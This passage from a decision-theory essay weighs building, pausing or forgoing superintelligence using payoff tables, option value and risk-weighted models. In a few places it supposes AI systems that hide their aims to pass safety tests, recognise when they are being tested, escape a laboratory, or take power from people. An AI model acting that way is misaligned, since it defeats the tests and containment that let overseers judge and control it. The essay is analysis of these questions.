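- Relabelling the states makes no difference, so no state counts as more likely than another.
- Listing the same state twice makes no difference.

The axiom about listing a state twice rules out both leximin, whose verdict changed when we split the disasters, and giving every state an equal chance. Of the rules that satisfy this axiom and a few more technical conditions, only maximin meets Chernoff's requirement in full. If we relax that requirement so that a new option may affect the ranking of the others when it is the sole best option in some state, only minimax regret remains.

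Anyone who finds Chernoff's objection decisive therefore has to accept maximin or give up another axiom, for example by using probabilities. But slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics, quote Savage's complaint that maximin can lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they gather.

Puppe and Schlag found a gap in the argument for maximin that affects the simplest AI table. They consider a choice between an option that yields 0 or 20 and one that always yields 1. If no other outcomes are possible, choosing either one violates none of the axioms. The choice between building AI (0 or 100) and forgoing it (always 40) has the same form. Nothing possible in the deadly state is better than 40, and nothing possible in the safe state is worse, so the axioms don't determine how to trade one state against the other. Adding the pause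 closes the gap by making 80 possible in the deadly state and 30 possible in the safe one.

Later work has clarified when the list of options matters. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye 2011) brings together several versions of the theory and treats a violation of Chernoff's requirement as evidence that the chooser perceives ambiguity. On this reading, if a government's ranking of building and forgoing AI depends on whether a pause is available, this shows that the government has no settled probability that AI is safe.

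Two of Stoye's axioms, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also discusses, limit when adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Under the first, the list of options doesn't affect the ranking when each option's result is the same in every state. Under the second, new options can't reorder the old ones if, in every state, at least one old option is still among the best. Adding a pause can therefore change the ranking of building and forgoing only if pausing would be better than both in some credible state.

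### Could humanity build part of a superintelligence?

Each option in the tables is all or nothing. When people can divide a choice, minimax regret often recommends a mixture. Manski's standard example is a disease with two treatments, where nobody knows which works better. Under maximin, every patient gets the treatment whose worst result is better, while under minimax regret, some patients get one treatment and the rest get the other, so that no single mistake affects them all.

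In the original AI table, his formula makes the share that builds equal to the largest regret of forgoing divided by the sum of the two largest regrets:

60 / (60 + 40) = 60 per cent.

If AI is safe, the 40 per cent that forgoes it loses 60 points, for an overall regret of 24. If AI is deadly, the 60 per cent that builds it loses 40 points, which also gives 24. The largest regret from building outright is 40, so the mixture looks considerably better.

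The switch to Forgo would also disappear if people could divide their effort between building and pausing. The best mixture would be about 47 per cent Build and 53 per cent Pause, with a largest regret of about 37, and Forgo would get no share. Even a mixture of 30 per cent Build and 70 per cent Pause would be worth 51 if AI is safe and 56 if it is deadly, more than Forgo's 40 in either case.

But it is unclear what building 60 per cent of a superintelligence would mean. It could mean that countries with 60 per cent of the world's population build it and the rest abstain. A deadly AI would kill people in both groups, so the regret in the deadly state would still be the full 40, and the world would have given up some of the benefits without reducing it. Manski's case is different because a bad treatment harms only the patients who receive it.

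It could also mean building a system with 60 per cent of the capability, but danger probably doesn't rise in proportion to capability. If the weaker system is too limited to take control, it is a form of narrow AI, and people can have its benefits while forgoing advanced AI. Stopping at 60 per cent doesn't make people any safer if the system is still capable enough to kill everyone.

A lottery is the only mixture that fits the arithmetic exactly. Humanity could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance of building and a 40 per cent chance of forgoing, and the average regret over possible draws would be 24 in either state. One of Milnor's axioms supports this, as it holds that randomising between two equally good options is at least as good as choosing either. After the draw, however, humanity would be either building AI or forgoing it, with the same possible regret of 40 or 60 as without the lottery.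 Persuading people to accept the result would also be very difficult, especially since those who disliked it could ask for another draw.

People can divide some decisions about advanced AI. A laboratory can split its computing power between capability and safety research, and a government can license a system for some uses and not others. If a licensed medical system turns out to be faulty, the mistake harms only its patients. Dividing decisions this way would not limit the harm from a system that could kill everyone.

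## Does the chance to wait and learn favour delay?

A government can delay building a superintelligence until it knows more, even though it cannot build only part of one. If it waits and learns that AI would be safe, it can still go ahead, whereas it cannot reverse a decision to build AI that turns out to be deadly. Many people treat this difference as a reason to delay, and half a century ago economists worked out the conditions under which it is one.

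### What is an open choice worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can use whatever people learn about its value when deciding again next year, whereas building on it destroys the wilderness for good. They showed that planners who overlook this difference lean too far towards development, and they called the value these planners miss quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed much the same idea under the name option value.

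Suppose that, in the first payoff table, AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and waiting reduces the payoff by 5 points whatever happens afterwards.

| Course | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 | 60 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 60 − 5 | 55 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 35 | 71 |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it, 71 − 55 = 16 points. All of it comes from the deadly state. There is a 40 per cent chance that the government discovers the danger in time and gets 40 points more than it would have got by building.

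Written as a formula, quasi-option value is

E[the value of the best option in each state] − the expected value of the best single option,

which here is 76 − 60. It can't be negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that it doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a person who doesn't mind gambling should count it. It does require both new information and the freedom to act on it. A government that would build whatever it learned gains nothing by learning.

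People often confuse quasi-option value with the overall case for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann found this mistake in an article by the economist Myrick Freeman, and pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the 1974 paper had itself warned that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. If the chance of safety were 90 per cent, the quasi-option value would be 4 points, less than the 5 points lost by waiting, so building now would be slightly better (90 against 89). With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better when the chance of safety is between about 8 and 88 per cent. The quasi-option value is highest, at 24 points, when the chance is 40 per cent and building and forgoing are equally good.

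The government probably won't learn the whole truth, so suppose instead that it gets a test that every safe system passes and some deadly systems fail. The test's quasi-option value is 16 points multiplied by the share of deadly systems it catches, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 31 per cent of them. It might not catch that many, because a capable system that was hiding its aims could be just the kind that passes. Information has no quasi-option value if it can't change the decision. Under expected utility, this is true of a study that could move the chance of safety from 60 per cent only to 50 or 70, because building is the better option in either case.

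Waiting may also be dangerous. If there is a chance *h* of losing everything during the wait, waiting to learn the truth is worth

76 × (1 − *h*) − 5,

which falls below 60 once *h* is above about 14.5 per cent. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the danger would take more than 150 years to reach that level, though at 1 per cent a year it would take less than 16. So on these numbers a short wait survives most estimates of the background risk, provided that it really does teach people whether AI is safe.

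### Does knowledge come from waiting or from building?

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can get it only by developing, the chance to learn favours developing rather than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann accept this and give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. They think most environmental cases are different. For example, a biologist can study the medical uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

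AI researchers can study the inner workings of existing models while nobody trains a stronger one, but some dangers may appear only in stronger models. The case for building modest systems is good if they reveal what people need to know about superintelligence. But if only a superintelligence can show whether superintelligence is safe, the information arrives after the irreversible step and has no quasi-option value.

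Economists have mostly modelled learning by waiting separately from learning by doing, in which people discover the harms of AI as they adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) covers the first, and Gans (2025) covers the second. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both in one model.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A firm decides at each date how far to scale it up, and can't scale it back down. The firm and its regulator learn as the technology grows and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm gives less weight to harm, relative to gains, than society does, so it would tend to scale up too far too soon.

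The regulator's best policy is to cap the technology and adjust the cap as new information arrives. At each date, the cap is the level the regulator would choose if it were running the project itself. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax.

To see why this works, suppose the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than steering the technology itself, and the cap achieves at least that result. If the firm does have private information, it can use it under the cap only to go slower. A firm that cares less than society about harm will slow down only for news that should worry society at least as much, so its private information can't make the expected result worse than under the regulator's own plan.

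This guarantee holds in the worst case over everything the firm might know or want. It differs from maximin's guarantee because the regulator assigns an ordinary probability to the technology being harmful and maximises expected value. If the regulator thought AI was very probably safe, its cap on speed could be high. The theorem therefore favours caps over other ways of regulating a firm, but does not show that the cap should be low.

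Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon. Other policies may look good at first but later become clearly inferior to some alternative, as the technology grows or as the regulator rules out some of its fears about the firm. The adaptive limit therefore doesn't need a binding commitment to survive, which is useful in politics because one government can seldom bind the next.

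The model sets the value of having no technology at zero, whether the technology would have been beneficial or harmful. This fits the first payoff table, where subtracting 40 from every number makes forgoing worth zero in both states and building worth 60 or −40. It doesn't fit the table with a collapse that only AI could prevent, because forgoing is then much worse in a state where AI is safe, and the model leaves out catastrophe from abstaining. This omission affects the policy as well as the values, since a firm that cares too little about social harm might also care too little about preventing a collapse, and a cap can only slow a firm down.

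Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence that learning by doing has worked so far, but much weaker evidence that it would work for systems that could take control, because people can learn from their mistakes only if they survive them.

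### Why an early pause can help and a late one can hurt

Delay can also make the technology safer. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes this from learning, arguing that delay can beat acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become better. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines the second possibility and finds that a year of delay could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

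Gan asks whether a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is could still promise to cap the danger in any month and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from catching up.

At full speed, development takes 18 months in this example, so the deadline allows 30. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's central estimate of their productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research, so the halvings take about 17 months in total. If researchers are less than 57 per cent as productive as that estimate, no policy can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

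Gan's own policy is a year of safety research followed by the original development path. It fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the central estimate. Between 57 and 69 per cent, nobody knows whether any policy would work. The 8 per cent risk applies when productivity is 69 per cent of the central estimate. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services.

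Better knowledge of productivity would be valuable, again because it would let a regulator choose a different policy. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central estimate, it could keep the same promises with seven and a half months of initial safety research, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent.

Gan's limit is less protective than it seems. A laboratory that ran at the limit for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the policy, the chance is 8 per cent because the danger stays far below the limit most of the time.

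The timing of a pause matters because a pause has two effects. Each month of research reduces all the danger still to come, while each month of waiting adds the danger of the models already in use. The net benefit of a month is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the protection gained in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead and *w* is the monthly danger of standing still. At the start, *A* is about 1.39 on Gan's scale, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.12 of the 1.39. By month 16 of the 18, the current model is already very dangerous and little danger remains ahead, so pausing at the usual rate of safety research makes things worse.

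Even a pause that taught nobody anything could reduce the risk if it came early. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly. In this model, such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points if it lasts 12 months and comes at the start, but raises it if it begins after about month 13. The gain from catching up faster is hard to trust because it assumes that rushing from one level to the next doesn't make each step disproportionately more dangerous, and people who worry about a sudden jump after a pause believe that it does.

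A later pause is sometimes better. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of development, and half of what researchers learned at the start became obsolete, the best time to begin a year-long pause would be month 9. Waiting until then would leave a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. This small difference is little reason to wait, especially since a pause planned for later might never happen.

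### How long would people alive today want to wait?

In the models behind his 97 per cent threshold, Bostrom also lets people choose a launch date. Every year of delay makes AI safer, but some people die who might have lived for centuries. If the risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, his formula implies that people should launch when it has come down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (one in 40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (one in 1,400). Beyond that point, another year costs more expected life than it saves.

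| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are proportions of the remaining risk. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible. With fast progress the work is soon done, and with very slow progress people would die waiting for small improvements. Discounting the future changes some of these results. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the wait for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year goes from nothing to 29 years, because the long life after launch counts for much less.

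The short waits depend on a questionable death rate. One in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of delay. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. He chose the constant rate to give an average of 40 more years of life, but real death rates are low now and rise as people age. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the wait for a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true answer is slightly lower, because the people now alive would get older during the wait. The lower death rate makes delays of a decade look much more reasonable, even for people who care only about those now alive, though it doesn't justify never building.

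Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers have the actual system to study and can use it to help with the work. In a typical version of his phased model, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months after the system exists, at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the current risk is 20 per cent, and 16 months if it is 50 per cent.

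When people can also speed up the years before the system exists, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the same example with a 20 per cent risk, they should skip the five years if they can, then pause for 16 months with the finished system, so they launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Gan's main example supports nearly the opposite policy, an immediate pause while models are still fairly safe. The disagreement is mostly about when AI becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's phased model, disaster can happen only at launch, so a finished system kept in a laboratory poses no risk, whereas in Gan's model every capable system in operation is dangerous. If the risk at launch is 20 per cent, a month of progress at Bostrom's fastest rate lowers it by about 1.9 percentage points. But pausing for that month would reduce humanity's chance of survival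 if the finished system had more than about a 2.3 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone in that time. Someone who doubts that a laboratory could contain such a system should therefore prefer an earlier pause.

None of these models includes quasi-option value, because in them people choose a launch date in advance and keep to it. Bostrom adds it by supposing that nobody knows how risky the finished system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. People then launch or keep working, depending on the results so far.

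| Version of the phased model | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, slower later progress | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| System exists now, faster later progress | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| System five years away, faster progress | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

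Tests always help in these results, but they don't always lead to more delay. In the middle row, they shorten the average wait by two years and slightly raise the average risk, because people with good test results don't need to wait as long as people without any. The chance to learn is a reason to keep the launch date open, which may mean launching sooner.

The gains are small partly because the tests are crude. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five and one with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times out of ten, so a few tests can hardly distinguish them. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. A company that has promised investors a release date may be unwilling or unable to delay it.

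### Is delay reversible?

Some losses during a delay are irreversible, such as deaths, but the argument for waiting assumes that only building is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If irreversibility alone were enough to rule out an action, it would also rule out delay.

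If safe AI would prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of people now alive. The delay would therefore save lives in expectation, among people now alive, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a well-used year of delay to do that at present, but almost nobody would expect a fiftieth year to do so.

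Someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives should wait longer. Ordinary deaths then drop out of Bostrom's formula, and the only harm in waiting is the chance that civilisation ends in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 0.9 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's model.

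*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility comes in degrees, and that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. A country that waits may lose its lead and whatever influence that lead gave it over how others build AI. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could use up the public's patience, so that people refuse to pause again when it would do more good. These losses reduce the value of waiting, but a country that loses its lead can still bargain, and the public's patience can return after a scare.

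A permanent ban would remove the option to build later, which waiting was meant to preserve. In the payoff table, waiting to learn the truth is worth 71 if the government can still build afterwards and 35 if it ends up with a permanent ban. Waiting is better than building now as long as the chance of such a ban is below about 31 per cent. This limit is higher than the 14.5 per cent for losing everything, because a world stuck without AI is still worth 40 before subtracting the cost of waiting.

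A decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to build, but the difference is smaller than the slogan about irreversible harm suggests, and being able to build later is little help to a patient who has a year to live.

### Can cautious people be better off not knowing?

Free information is never harmful under expected utility, but it can be under some of the cautious rules. The next table includes waiting to learn the truth as a separate option, which again loses 5 points. Regrets are in brackets, and the last two columns assume a 60 per cent chance of safety.

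| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected utility | REU (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 (0) | 0 (40) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Forgo | 40 (60) | 40 (0) | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait and learn | 95 (5) | 35 (5) | 35 | 5 | 71 | 56.6 |

Three of the four rules favour waiting. Maximin still favours forgoing AI, because in the worst case the government loses 5 points by waiting and then learns that it should have forgone AI from the start. Maximin would favour forgoing AI even if waiting lost the government only a hundredth of a point and showed for certain whether AI is safe. If waiting lost nothing, the two options would tie.

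Minimax regret strongly favours waiting here, but it would favour Build again if the analysis included a state in which AI would have been safe and the world is lost during the wait. The regret of waiting in that state is 105. The 14.5 per cent limit does not affect this result, since minimax regret gives the same verdict however unlikely the disaster is.

Under REU, learning the whole truth has a high value, but it can be rational to reject partial information even when it is free. Suppose the chance of safety is 70 per cent. With *k* = 2, building is worth 49 and forgoing AI is worth 40, so a cautious government builds. Someone then offers it a free study that is equally likely to raise the chance of safety to 80 per cent or lower it to 60. The government would still build after good news, but it would forgo AI after bad news, since building would then be worth only 36.

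Seen from the start, accepting the study gives a 40 per cent chance of safe AI, a 50 per cent chance of no AI and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The REU of that prospect is

0.9² × 40 + 0.4² × 60 = 42,

which is less than the 49 from building without the study. The government would rather not know. Under expected utility the study is useless, because building is better after either result, but it does no harm.

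The same example shows how REU can reverse an earlier plan, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. Before the study, the government most prefers to build regardless of the result. If the news is bad, it no longer wants to carry out that plan, although it knew this might happen and its values and attitude to risk have not changed.

A milder form of maximin, which economists use when people can give a range of probabilities, has a similar problem. It values each option at its lowest expected value across that range. Suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, so building is worth 60. A free test will soon be available that half of all systems pass, but nobody knows whether passing is a sign of safety or of a system clever enough to deceive its examiners. The share of safe systems could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent among those that pass, and the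 higher it is in that group, the lower it is among those that fail, falling from 90 to 30 per cent.

Whatever the test result, the lowest expected value of building is now 30, so the rule recommends forgoing AI. A government that foresaw this would want to build before the result came back, which is strange for a rule meant to encourage caution. The example is fairly plausible, given AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

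A government could avoid these reversals by committing in advance to its original plan. In the REU example, it would then accept the study and build even after bad news, with only a 60 per cent chance of safety, which it would by then consider too dangerous. It could instead refuse the study because it predicts that bad news would change its mind. Neither is attractive as public policy, and the commitment would be hard to keep after an election. Someone who wants to be cautious and still willing to learn could keep expected utility and give disaster a much lower value, since free information then never lowers expected utility. But that would mean giving up Buchak's reason for proposing REU, the idea that attitudes to risk are separate from how good or bad the outcomes are.

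## Does aversion to futures worse than extinction count for or against building?

Nearly every table so far gives extinction the lowest value, zero, but some outcomes may deserve a negative number. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) starts from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. It cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom said it would be worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. Some futures might likewise be worse for a civilisation than extinction.

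A long miserable future is one whose total value is lower than extinction's. A tyranny that never ends might qualify, and so might a civilisation that relies on the labour of suffering artificial minds. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, could still prefer a future with trillions of miserable lives to extinction if it held far more happy ones. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would count the same future as worse than extinction.

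### Pettigrew's four futures

REU gives a startling answer once a miserable future is possible. Pettigrew considers four possible futures, including the wonderful one worth 10¹⁹ units, where a unit is again one year of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | What happens | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderfully for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
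| Middling | A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | As many people for as long, most in unremitting pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. When extinction becomes less likely, the other three futures become more likely, each in proportion to the chance it already had. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore slightly raises the chance of misery as well as happiness.

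This hardly matters under expected utility, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. It matters a great deal under REU with *k* = 1.5, because the miserable future is the worst outcome and gets a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 in ten million, while the happy future is the best outcome and gets (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 0.3 in ten million.

| | Expected utility | REU (*k* = 1.5) |
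|---|---|---|
| Weight of the happy future | 100 in ten million | 0.3 in ten million |
| Weight of the miserable future | 1 in ten million | 1.5 in ten million |
| Effect of giving to the Happy Future Fund | +1 billion units | −9 million units |
| Effect of giving to the Quiet End Foundation | −1 billion units | +9 million units |

The ranking reverses when *k* passes about 1.4. A person that cautious would prefer a sure 38 new birds to an even chance of 100 or none, which doesn't seem eccentric. Yet the same attitude makes hastening extinction better than doing nothing, which in turn is better than preventing extinction.

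Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to act on this. The abstract of the published article describes the result as Pettigrew's "challenge to longtermism" and explicitly not as an argument for hastening extinction. His own conclusion is that he doesn't know what to conclude. (He also thinks the result may apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves, but that depends on whose attitude to risk should govern the choice.)

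Pettigrew shows that the result holds for other chances of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, and for other assumptions about how much a donation can achieve. Counting animals and artificial minds strengthens it, since they add to the happiness of the best future and the misery of the worst but barely change the value of extinction. The result is weaker if art and science are good in themselves. At *k* = 1.5, it fails if such achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, though at *k* = 1.6 they would have to make it around eight times as valuable.

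The value of the middling future and the chance of misery matter much more. If humanity lasted the full billion years in the middling future, a year of life there would be worth only a hundred-millionth as much as a year in the happy one. If it were worth a millionth as much, preventing extinction would rank higher until *k* reached about 230. The limit would also be about 230 if the chance of misery were one in a billion instead of one in ten million. The chance of misery is a guess, and anyone who thinks that ordinary human lives are clearly worth living has good reason to reject the value given to the middling future.

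### Why not make the future less miserable?

The donor's choice also leaves out other ways to reduce the chance of a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that someone who fears such a future could work on preventing permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. Any given cut in the chance of misery does more good if it makes a happy or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. This is true at every level of risk aversion, because those futures are better than extinction.

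A defender of Pettigrew's result could say that such threats are hard to remove for good, whereas extinction is final. Pettigrew considers charities that improve the mix of futures as well as changing the chance of extinction. At *k* = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead as the mix improves. At *k* = 1.7, it comes out ahead only if the money makes the middling future about five times as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future about ten times as likely. At *k* = 2, even nine and eighteen times are not enough. But these tests give both charities the same improvement, so they don't cover the option of spending everything on preventing misery.

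Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reply that a voluntary end to humanity would need everyone to stop having children, which even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect. Anyone trying to cause extinction would need something more violent, such as a great war fought with new weapons or a rush towards dangerous AI. Each of these could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off. Advanced AI, for instance, might take power from people without driving them extinct. So even someone who accepted all of Pettigrew's numbers would have no good reason to welcome reckless AI development.

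They also find a peculiarity in REU that resembles the case of the government that refused a free study. Their example has two planets, ours and a neighbour, whose civilisations will either both become utopias (70 per cent) or both become dystopias (30 per cent). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. At *k* = 2, this gamble is worth −2 for a single planet, so a cautious humanity would prefer to end itself. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing technology that could also stop civilisation from arising on the other planet.

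Waiting scores worse under REU than going extinct now (−15.5 against −2), even though it might prevent a second gamble that humanity considers unacceptable. Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the utopia (0.49 down to 0.12) than from the dystopia (0.51 down to 0.28). A person who wants less suffering in the universe and a person who wants less risk can therefore favor opposite choices, though both may call themselves cautious.

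### Misery in the AI decision

In the AI decision, the good outcome may be quite likely, which makes a large difference. Suppose the options have these chances.

| | Goes well | Extinction (0) | Long miserable future (−100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 70% (worth 100) | 25% | 5% |
| Forgo | 90% (worth 40) | 9% | 1% |

The numbers are illustrative. They make misery five times as likely if people build advanced AI, and as bad as the best future is good. At *k* = 2, REU gives

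Build: −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.70² × 100 = 39

Forgo: −100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.90² × 40 = 30.

| *k* | Build | Forgo | REU picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 | Build |
| 2 | 39 | 30 | Build |
| 3 | 20 | 26 | Forgo |

The verdict changes at a *k* of about 2.5. If every miserable outcome were replaced by extinction, it would change at about 3.6, so the possibility of misery counts against building here. That possibility changes the verdict only for people whose *k* lies between those two values.

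Pettigrew's own result would require far more caution. If a small reduction in extinction risk raised the chances of the other two outcomes of building in proportion, it would be an improvement until *k* reached about 9.6. REU can reduce the weight of a one-in-100,000 chance of a happy future almost to nothing, but it can't do that to a 70 per cent chance at any ordinary level of caution.

Real safety work might not raise the other chances in proportion, though. Extra work might cut the chance of extinction from 25 to 15 per cent, for example, but shift 4 of those 10 points to misery because the AI now keeps people alive without treating them well. The expected utility of building would then rise from 65 to 67, but at *k* = 3 its REU would fall from about 20 to 19. A very cautious person should therefore care what kind of failure safety research prevents.

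The comparison depends mostly on which path is more likely to lead to misery. The next table varies those chances. When forgoing carries a 5 per cent chance of misery, it has an 85 per cent chance of going well and a 10 per cent chance of leading to extinction.

| Chance of misery if people build | Chance of misery if they forgo | REU picks Build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Until *k* is about 2.5 |
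| 5% | 5% | Until *k* is about 4.7 |
| 1% | 5% | At every *k* |

In the middle row, the miserable outcomes add the same amount to both sides and cancel out, however bad they are. In the bottom row, aversion to them counts in favor of building.

The verdict also depends on how bad a miserable future would be. With the chances in the top row, forgoing AI has the higher REU at *k* = 2 if a miserable future is worth less than about −214, and the higher expected utility if it is worth less than about −850. People who hold that nothing can make up for extreme suffering would set no lower limit on this value. For them, only the chance of misery counts, so they should forgo AI even if that lowered the chance only from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent.

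The rules without probabilities react more sharply. Here is the first payoff table with two more states, and with regrets in brackets.

| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | AI brings misery | Misery unless AI prevents it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 (0) | 0 (40) | −100 (140) | 100 (0) | 140 |
| Forgo | 40 (60) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | −100 (200) | 200 |

With only the first two columns, minimax regret picks Build. Adding the third column changes its verdict to Forgo, whose largest regret is 60 compared with 140 for Build, and adding the fourth changes it back. Maximin picks Forgo with two or three columns, but the fourth makes the options tie at −100. If misery were credible only without AI, maximin would pick Build, even though building might kill everyone.

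### What could make a world without advanced AI miserable?

A future is worse than extinction only if it is bad on balance and stays bad for a very long time. This rules out much of what people fear from a world without advanced AI. A nuclear war would cause terrible suffering, but the survivors would probably either recover or die out. A war seems unlikely to keep most people in agony for thousands of years.

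Tyranny is a better candidate for a future worse than extinction. Past tyrannies have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and their rulers have eventually died. Surveillance by narrow AI might weaken the first limit without any advanced system. A lasting ban on AI could add to the danger if governments could enforce it only by watching everyone. Still, a tyranny run by people would have to survive thousands of changes of ruler to be permanent, and many people who live under harsh governments have lives worth living.

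The present world might already be bad because of how farmed animals live. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, more than eight for every person now alive. Pettigrew notes that the well-being of livestock has plummeted as their numbers have grown, while human well-being has risen. Someone who thinks this suffering outweighs human happiness should score forgoing AI below zero. If the usual outcome of forgoing AI were worth −10 instead of 40, building it would score higher than forgoing it until *k* reached about 6, provided that safe AI ended the suffering.

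But people might end factory farming without advanced AI. Sotala and Gloor report an argument that people who cause such suffering are "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farms if growing meat from cells became cheaper. That seems true of many consumers, and cheap cultured meat doesn't obviously require a superintelligence. A superintelligence serving people who like meat also might not close the farms.

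Wild animals may suffer in even greater numbers, from hunger, disease and predators. Their suffering would continue if humanity went without AI, but also if humanity died out in a way that spared other life, so it gives no reason to rank a world without AI below extinction. It does give some reason to build AI, because a powerful and compassionate civilisation might find ways to help these animals. But a civilisation that valued wilderness might equally well spread it to other planets, along with the suffering in it.

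### What could advanced AI make worse?

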